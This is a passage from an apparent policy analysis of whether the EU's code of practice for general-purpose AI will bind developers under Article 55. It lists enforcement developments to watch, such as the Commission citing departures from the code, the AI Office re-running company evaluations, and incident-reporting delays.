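The two readings are partly about different commitments. The code's reporting commitments probably bind already, because the office can easily prove that a document is missing or late. Its commitments on how much risk is acceptable are much less certain, since the office would have to show that a company's own judgement was wrong. Several things that could happen in the next year or two would help to settle this:

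- The Commission could cite a company's departure from the code, or from its own framework, as evidence that it broke Article 55. That would make the code the legal yardstick. A case about incomplete answers would show only that companies have to reply.
- The research exemption could defeat the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. The code would then have little force before release, whatever it says about testing.
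- The office could repeat a company's evaluation and get a different result. What matters is whether the company then raises its safeguards, lowers a threshold or delays a release. Short and Toffel found that factories were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators inspected them heavily, so the number of such checks may matter more than the number of warnings about recalls.
- The Commission could publish how long companies take to report incidents, even without naming them. Late reports with no consequence would be strong evidence for the sceptics.
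- Meta could face closer questioning than the signatories do, or other companies could follow it out. If developers began to abandon the safety chapter, as platforms abandoned parts of the disinformation code before their first audits, they would presumably be expecting the office to hold them to it.
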